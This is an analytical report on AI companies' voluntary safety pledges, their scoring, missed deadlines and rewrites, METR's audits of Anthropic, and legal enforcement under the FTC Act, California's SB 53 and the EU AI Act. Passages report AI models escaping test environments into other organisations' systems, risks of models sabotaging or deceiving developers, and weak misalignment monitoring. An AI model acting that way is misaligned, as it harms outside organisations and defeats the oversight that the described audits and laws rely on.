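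A pledge also differs from a declaration, such as a carmaker's label on a finished car, because it describes what an AI company will do with models that may not exist yet. Nobody can show on the day of signing that the pledge is false, so outsiders have to wait and compare it with what the company later does or reports having done.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Outsiders could check some of the commitments much more easily than others.

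| Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities, using staff and outside experts | Test reports, if the company publishes them |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | Very little, because the exchanges are private |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Very little, because security plans are confidential |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | The terms of the reward scheme |
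| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | The product itself |
| Report on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | The reports |
| Do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | Published research |
| Apply AI to major social problems and help people understand it | Announcements and funded projects |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards, so the third commitment is among the most important for safety. It is also one of the hardest to check.

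Only one commitment, to report on models, required companies to publish anything. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House set up no procedure for monitoring the other seven. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody formally withdrew the companies' commitments.

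The scope was also loose. The July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, this meant a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could release one model after another without the pledge applying. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which closed that gap for the companies that joined later.

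### What sixteen companies could show

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. The commitment on model weights, for instance, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. They scored all 16 signatories on what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently judged each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, recording a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

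The average score was 53 per cent, and no company satisfied every indicator. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The average score for securing model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, meeting two of the three indicators each. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 per cent, which is in some ways more surprising, because companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their defences against theft but need to publicise a reward for it to attract reports.

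A company that published nothing on an indicator scored zero, just like one whose documents showed too little. The researchers considered this fair because the commitments were public, the companies had spoken in favour of transparency, and each company controlled its own score, since leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. They acknowledged that a company might have kept a promise without saying so, especially on security. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed something without making theft easier.

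Nvidia's zero on model weights could therefore mean that its security was weak or that it didn't discuss it. Other choices pushed scores up. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or pictures, yet they got full credit for labelling such output. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides abuse from investigators. The researchers also largely accepted company documents as true. The 53 per cent thus measures how many promises the companies could show they had kept, as Connolly's count of Safe Harbor websites measured paperwork. The share they actually kept could be higher or lower.

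The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, and the researchers suspected that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. That is plausible, since the White House presumably drafted the commitments with those seven companies. Only two of the indicators were met by every company. One was reporting what its models can do, which companies also do to advertise them. The other was joining a forum for sharing information, for which membership of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute was enough.

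Some of the wording was too vague to score. One commitment calls for "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", and almost any large company can point to something it does under those headings. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges define what counts as fulfilling them and require a public report after, say, six months.

### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

The next large pledge, made at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, was more precise. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more companies joined later. Each framework had to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep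 its risk below the thresholds.

Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The frameworks are broadly similar. A developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and tests its models for it at set points during development. If a model has the ability, or comes close, the developer must add stronger safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter protection of the weights, before going further.

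Anyone could check whether a framework existed by the deadline. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, compared with 20 signatories. It was harder to check whether a company followed its framework, because the developer chose the thresholds, ran the tests, decided whether the model had passed and could rewrite the document afterwards. This gave the developer about as much control as a food company has over a safety determination it does not disclose.

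Reviewers who assessed the quality of the frameworks gave much lower marks than Wang and colleagues. Stelling and colleagues (2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, compared twelve frameworks with risk management in other dangerous industries and scored them between 8 and 35 per cent. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven developers in July 2025. Anthropic did best with a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. In its next index, that December, the institute again gave no overall grade above C+.

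The reviewers were applying tougher standards, so these lower marks do not show that companies got worse after 2024. The average score in the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an academic survey of what developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. But many of the indicators and some of the companies changed between those years, so only part of that fall is likely to be real.

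### Late reports and missed dates

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, just in time for the Paris summit. The draft applied only to future models, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. May came and went without one, and the company gave no public explanation. It published the final framework on 20 August, 102 days late.

xAI had released Grok 4 on 9 July without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests. Researchers at rival companies complained. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published the card on the same day as the framework, six weeks after releasing the model.

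Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card three weeks later. The company said that the release was "experimental" and that it had done safety testing beforehand. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model, but it confirmed that the institute had received the model only after its release.

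OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its safety report three months later. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a report and said there would not be one, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". In the 2023 commitments, the companies had promised reports on "significant" new releases within the pledge's scope. Terms like "frontier" and "significant" let a company decide for itself whether it owes a report. Safe Harbor members whose certifications lapsed had no such discretion, because their renewal dates were fixed.

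xAI's framework is the closest counterpart to a lapsed certification, because the company set a date, missed it and went on presenting itself as a participant. Google's card is similar if one accepts that an experimental release to the public is still a release. As with the privacy schemes, the lapse is poor evidence about conduct. xAI may have tested Grok 4 thoroughly and Google may have tested Gemini thoroughly, but for those weeks nobody outside could read the results. The commitments also had no public register to mark a late company "not current", so it fell to journalists and campaigners to notice.

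Anthropic has reported some of its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of required tests three days late. In August 2026 it disclosed a more serious lapse in its second risk report, which covered February to July. There was a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that help stop people from using a model for weapons work. The company took eleven months to notice the gap, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary. Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result.

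That was a lapse in the protection, which is closer to a substantive violation than to an expired badge. Anthropic disclosed it publicly, which counts in its favour. Carmakers also start most recalls themselves, though the law requires them to report defects. Anthropic described other incidents in the same risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic's report is 186 pages long, and any count of failures will make a company that publishes that much about its risks look worse than one that publishes ten pages.

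OpenAI's promise of computing power is harder to classify. In July 2023 it said that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling AI systems smarter than people. The magazine *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI had just dissolved the team after its two leaders left, and said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. If *Fortune*'s sources were right, OpenAI failed to do what it had promised, although it could say that it had until 2027 and had never promised to use the share through one team. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without a public account of how OpenAI allocates its computing power.

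### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In February 2025 Google removed its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security.

That April OpenAI revised its safety framework. The new version no longer tracks persuasion as a dangerous ability, and it lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, would announce the decision, and would keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

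In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. Anthropic disclosed the change in the framework's public history, but the timing suggests that it would otherwise have struggled to meet the standard.

In its original framework, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The largest revision, on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to do this unilaterally and replaced it with promises of regular risk reports and a published plan of its safety goals. According to *Time* magazine, Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared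 Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on.

Kaplan's argument is serious. If a careful developer pauses and three careless ones do not, the world may end up with worse models and no better safeguards. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and won much credit for it. The change is also in some tension with the promise Anthropic and others made in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain, although a company that sets its own thresholds can probably comply with both the Seoul promise and the new policy.

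In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that cited the February decision and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week. In February, Kaplan had in effect given the company's answer on pausing. The statement shows how much trust a company can lose by openly revising a pledge, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic broke a promise then in force.

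An AI company can openly amend its own safety framework and comply with the new text the next day. Lapsed certifications have no real equivalent, because a member of Safe Harbor could not edit the seven principles. Readers who know about an amendment can at least adjust their trust, provided the company keeps the old versions online.

In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed its list of the 2023 White House commitments from its website. The removal was careless but did not withdraw any promise. Anthropic responded that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how its work matched them.

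### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers had little to examine until developers began writing down why they thought their models were safe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt at this in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that Anthropic's framework might later impose. They judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by taking harmful actions on their own initiative. METR reviewed the report, and Anthropic published the review alongside it.

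The reviews continued in 2026. In March, METR (2026) assessed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and then a revised version. In May, METR (2026) did much the same with a section on the risk of AI automating AI research. Both times, it expected Anthropic to make similar revisions to the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily.

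In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The clearest audit finding came on 20 October 2026, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the new estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk of catastrophe as of July, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

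This is like an auditor agreeing that a company is solvent while having little faith in its books. The distinction matters because models become more capable every few months. A conclusion that depends on their limits has to be established again with each release, and Jurkovic and colleagues doubted that the existing methods would detect the change.

The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. A company that wanted only praise could have blocked the review, so its publication is some evidence of Anthropic's good faith, but not of the good faith of developers that never commissioned a review.

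In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. He urged every frontier developer to do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun receiving nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic kept no veto over their risk analysis, according to the Japanese editor Akinai Kanehiro (2026).

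METR published its first results from a high-access assessment on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated its threshold for automated research since its previous report. Because a developer can change a threshold and then judge whether its own model has crossed it, METR's disagreement is valuable, even though METR found only that a crossing was plausible and did not find a breach.

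METR had more access for its November work than for its October review, but the public saw less of the reasoning behind its conclusions. Anthropic had kept a veto over the October review and removed nothing. It gave up the veto for the November work but could still redact information that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Where it could, METR listed which kinds of evidence it had and hadn't been able to discuss in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's overall conclusions about risk were published without redactions.

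Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. He quoted METR's disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He wrote that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

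The objection about authority is the stronger one. Amodei made the comparison to bank supervisors, who can also work inside the firms they oversee, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The objection about friendships is fair too, though METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against the idea that friendships decide its findings. TRUSTe told the public far less than METR has about the companies that paid it.

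### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page voluntary agreement known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in the agreement means AI in general, because Trump prefers that name. The agreement followed a June order that created a voluntary government review of frontier models before their release. PPC Land described the order as reviving a review Trump had abolished 17 months earlier.

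*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control, each of which companies "should" establish.

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
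2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The concern about hacking came after Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

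The third layer improves on what the White House asked for in 2023, which included outside testing of models but not an outside audit of the company's controls. The fourth lets the auditor report to someone other than the managers being audited. At Boeing, specialists who knew about the pilot's slow reaction in the simulator apparently had no such channel they trusted. A diligent board committee could learn of a similar problem early.

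The accord is weaker than its predecessor in other respects. The reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires companies to publish them, whereas the 2023 signatories had at least promised public reports on their models. "Should" is also weaker than "will". The companies hire their own auditors, as TRUSTe's customers did, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the text names no auditors. Without published reports, outsiders cannot compare a lenient auditor with a strict one.

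Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) nevertheless took the agreement as a sign that the United States would stick with self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, was more favorable, calling the accord in many ways a positive step that left some questions unanswered.

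Five of the six signatories had also signed the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues scored those five between 50 per cent (Nvidia) and 83 per cent (OpenAI). The sixth, xAI, is now part of SpaceX and had missed its own deadline in 2025. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023 and scored above the average, did not sign this time.

### Deadlines and the Super Intelligence Force

The accord initially set no deadlines, so for two months outsiders could not have called any signatory late. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC is among its leaders (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It started with a 120-day timetable and told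 the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines, and the White House published them on social media that evening. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| What each company agreed to do | By |
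|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Say which technical controls it will introduce, and when | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent directors meet and check its compliance | End of January 2027 |

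The dates make the accord much easier to check. By New Year's Day, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal to answer will be informative. The last commitment is the weakest because companies only have to aim to hold the meeting, so failing to hold it would not necessarily break the commitment. It is also a little strange that each company must hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the minimum standards that the auditor will presumably check. The accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

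The agreement remains nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty under it for missing a deadline. The task force can still embarrass that company publicly or make its dealings with the government more difficult, which may be a considerable threat to companies that sell to federal agencies. But this pressure depends on whether the administration chooses to apply it, and it is less of a threat to a company on good terms with the White House.

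By early December the signatories had mainly agreed to a timetable. Anthropic could cite METR's six embedded staff as a start on external evaluation, but that arrangement came from Amodei's separate pledge, and METR's work so far has been about risk from particular models. An auditor under the accord would have to examine whether the company's controls work, including filters like the one that failed unnoticed at Anthropic for eleven months.

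## What happens when an AI company breaks a pledge

A developer that misses a deadline under the White House accord will owe no fine for it. Its promises can still get it into legal trouble, because American consumer law covers misleading statements even when nobody had to make them. California also requires the largest developers to write a safety framework and follow it, and EU law requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. In early December 2026, public authorities had these main routes open to them:

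| Law | What triggers it | Who can act | Maximum fine | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | A misleading statement that matters to customers | FTC | None for a first violation, then $53,088 for each violation of an order | Investigation under way |
| California's SB 53 | Breaking one's own framework, or a false statement about it | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | A watchdog has alleged breaches, but no case is known |
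| EU AI Act | Breach of the duties on general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Formal investigations reportedly planned |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | State and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation | Suit against OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Florida's deceptive practices law | A deceptive or unfair practice | State attorney general | $10,000 per violation | Suit against OpenAI, June 2026 |

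### Three statements under deception law

Under section 5, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the customer's choice. Suppose an invented developer has put three sentences on its website:

- "Safety is at the heart of everything we build."
- "We will publish a safety report within 30 days of every major release."
- "Before releasing this model, we tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon."

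The slogan about the heart of the company would almost never support a case on its own, because nobody can say what would make it false. The FTC generally does not challenge such language. The slogan could create legal trouble for the company if internal messages showed that its leaders did not believe it.

The promise to publish reports is more useful to the FTC because anyone can see when a report is late. But a late report does not prove deception. The promise states an intention, so it was misleading when made only if the company never meant to keep it or had no realistic prospect of doing so. The FTC's case gets stronger if the company skips several reports and leaves the promise online, because it is then telling new customers something it knows to be untrue.

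The FTC would normally presume that customers cared about an express promise, but a company can try to show otherwise. xAI, for example, could plausibly argue that few people chose Grok because a revised framework was due in May 2025. Section 5 also protects business customers, and a bank or hospital that had compared developers' safety policies before buying would be a better witness for the FTC.

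The claim about the weapons test could support the strongest case because it is specific and concerns safety, and the company either ran the test or did not. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a developer that described a weak test as thorough would be at risk. A developer that tested an early version and then released a more capable one without saying so might be at risk too.

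The agency has already brought similar cases against smaller AI companies. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98 per cent accuracy when independent testing had found 53 per cent. Workado settled without a fine and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. Anyone could check Workado's tool by feeding it text, but outsiders cannot rerun a weapons test on a model as it stood before release. A case against a frontier developer would therefore depend on the company's own documents.

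Google and Meta are under FTC orders and could be fined for breaking them, but the orders concern privacy, so a false claim about testing a model for weapons risks would probably not violate them.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The companies had signed the White House accord a day earlier (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force behind the accord's deadlines, so he is encouraging companies to make promises that his agency might later enforce.

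On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. A deception case compares what a company did with what it told people, and the request covers both. But the FTC can also act against unfair practices that cause serious harm, even if the company made no misleading statement, so the request does not show which theory the agency prefers.

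The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. It also sent demands to people at other AI companies but did not name them, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Companies selling shares have to list their risks, so this was not an admission. Anthropic had also warned that it expected the government to keep singling it out.

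An investigation does not establish a violation, and the FTC has announced no complaint against either company. In the Safe Harbor years, it closed many privacy investigations without making them public. But it can now make a developer hand over documents, which METR and the journalists who noticed late model cards could not do.

### Do such cases teach companies to promise less?

If a company can get into trouble only over what it says, its lawyers have an obvious reason to advise it to say less. A developer can avoid breaking a safety framework by not having one, and publishing a 186-page risk report gives the FTC more statements to check.

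Some of the older record supports this worry. A 2004 study of Safe Harbor noted that clearer promises exposed companies to more legal risk, and TRUSTe could have complied with its settlement, for most of its seals, by promising fewer reviews. But Safe Harbor kept growing through 2014 and 2015, when the FTC brought 29 cases. Companies evidently thought membership was worth the risk, though the risk was limited because the usual penalty was an order to stop making false claims.

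The timing of AI companies' retreats is mixed evidence that they feared liability. Google dropped its weapons pledge and OpenAI loosened its framework in early 2025, before any American law made frameworks binding, so fear of liability isn't needed to explain those changes. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, less than two months after California's law took effect. Fear of liability fits that timing better, but the company's chief science officer gave competition as the reason.

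Liability may well push companies away from commitments to pause and towards reports and procedures they know they can deliver, like those in Anthropic's revised framework. A regulator can check a report more easily than a promise to pause. But a promise to pause would matter more in an emergency, so this shift would lose something valuable even if companies made just as many promises.

The objection is strongest against deception law on its own, because that law punishes false statements but allows companies to say nothing. A law that requires every large developer to publish a framework takes away that option, though a developer can still write a weak one.

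### Laws that bind developers to their own frameworks

California passed the first such law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened experts to advise on a replacement, according to the legislative analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The replacement, SB 53, passed the state Senate 37 to 0 and took effect in January 2026.

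Under SB 53, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the framework must cover, among other things, the security of unreleased model weights and the company's internal use of its models. For each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them.

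The rule on honesty forbids a company from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework. A statement is exempt if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The exemption covers only statements, so a company that fails to follow its framework because it honestly misread it cannot rely on the exemption.

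Under SB 53, the company still decides what its framework requires. It can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A developer therefore breaks the law mainly when it violates a rule that is still in its published framework. Most of the retreats from safety pledges in 2025 and 2026 would have been legal, since the companies announced them.

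Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just large enough for the full rules to apply, that is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Suppose, hypothetically, that skipping a required test let such a company release a model early and earn an extra $20 million. Even if it were certain to be caught and fined $1 million, it would still gain $19 million. The fine would deter a company of this size only if combined with other consequences, such as lost customers or a broader lawsuit.

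Detecting broken pledges depends heavily on employees, as it did at Boeing. SB 53 protects certain staff who report serious dangers or violations of the law, and large developers must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but can win only court orders and lawyers' fees, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025). That gives little incentive to someone who would be leaving a well-paid job at an AI company. The attorney general's office has planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, which should help it assess employees' reports.

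New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the text of California's law, including the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has already opened registration for large developers, so it will have an official list of the companies that must publish a framework, which the AI pledges have lacked.

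Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor inside the company can look for breaches that outsiders would not notice, such as a test that staff skipped or a filter that stopped working. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have the same reason as TRUSTe to keep the customer happy.

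Developers have not always resisted these laws. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it publicly said the law should go further. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought OpenAI might partly want to prevent a catastrophe but could also gain from creating an obstacle for competitors. That possible gain does not make the proposal a bad one.

### The first alleged breaches of SB 53

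In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it had used since 2023.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI released the model without the special safeguards the framework called for on models with high cyber risk. The safeguards were meant to stop such models from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

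OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the watchdog had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

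The disagreement is over what the framework required and whether the model was autonomous. On the first question, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. If he is right, OpenAI changed the rule in the safety report when it should have amended the framework first. On the second, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its internal experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

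OpenAI's explanation is a reasonable defence against a charge of making false statements, because the company disclosed its interpretation of the framework on the day of the release. It helps less against a charge of not following the framework, where good faith is no excuse and a court would have to decide what the text meant. The Midas Project's best point is that OpenAI wrote the text and could have clarified it before the release.

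The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The public therefore could not tell whether anyone in authority had looked at the allegation.

A stronger allegation followed in September. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new legal requirements. It committed the company to assessing each new model for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, and to assigning a risk tier from one to three in each category. OpenAI then released a preview and a full version of GPT-5.6, followed by GPT-6 Astra, without publishing tiers for any of them. The Midas Project counted at least three violations, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest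 model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices corresponded to particular regulations. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

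OpenAI might answer that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them. That defense would be weak for loss of control, because SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it makes under its framework. This allegation is also much easier to check than February's, because an investigator needs only to read the framework and the safety reports, much as Connolly compared websites with the Safe Harbor list. As with an expired badge, the gap does not prove that the models were unsafe or that OpenAI ignored the risk.

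If a court agreed and counted one violation per release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. No SB 53 case had become public by early December. The attorney general did act against OpenAI that autumn, but mainly over incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing. He opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His office said it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

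### The European Union

European law puts more pressure on developers than SB 53 does, because a company cannot avoid its duties by promising less. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements and show the European Commission by other means that it does.

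Signatories to the safety chapter commit to writing a framework, following it, and giving the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They must always consider the same four risks that appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. A missing assessment of loss of control could therefore cause OpenAI trouble with the EU as well as with California.

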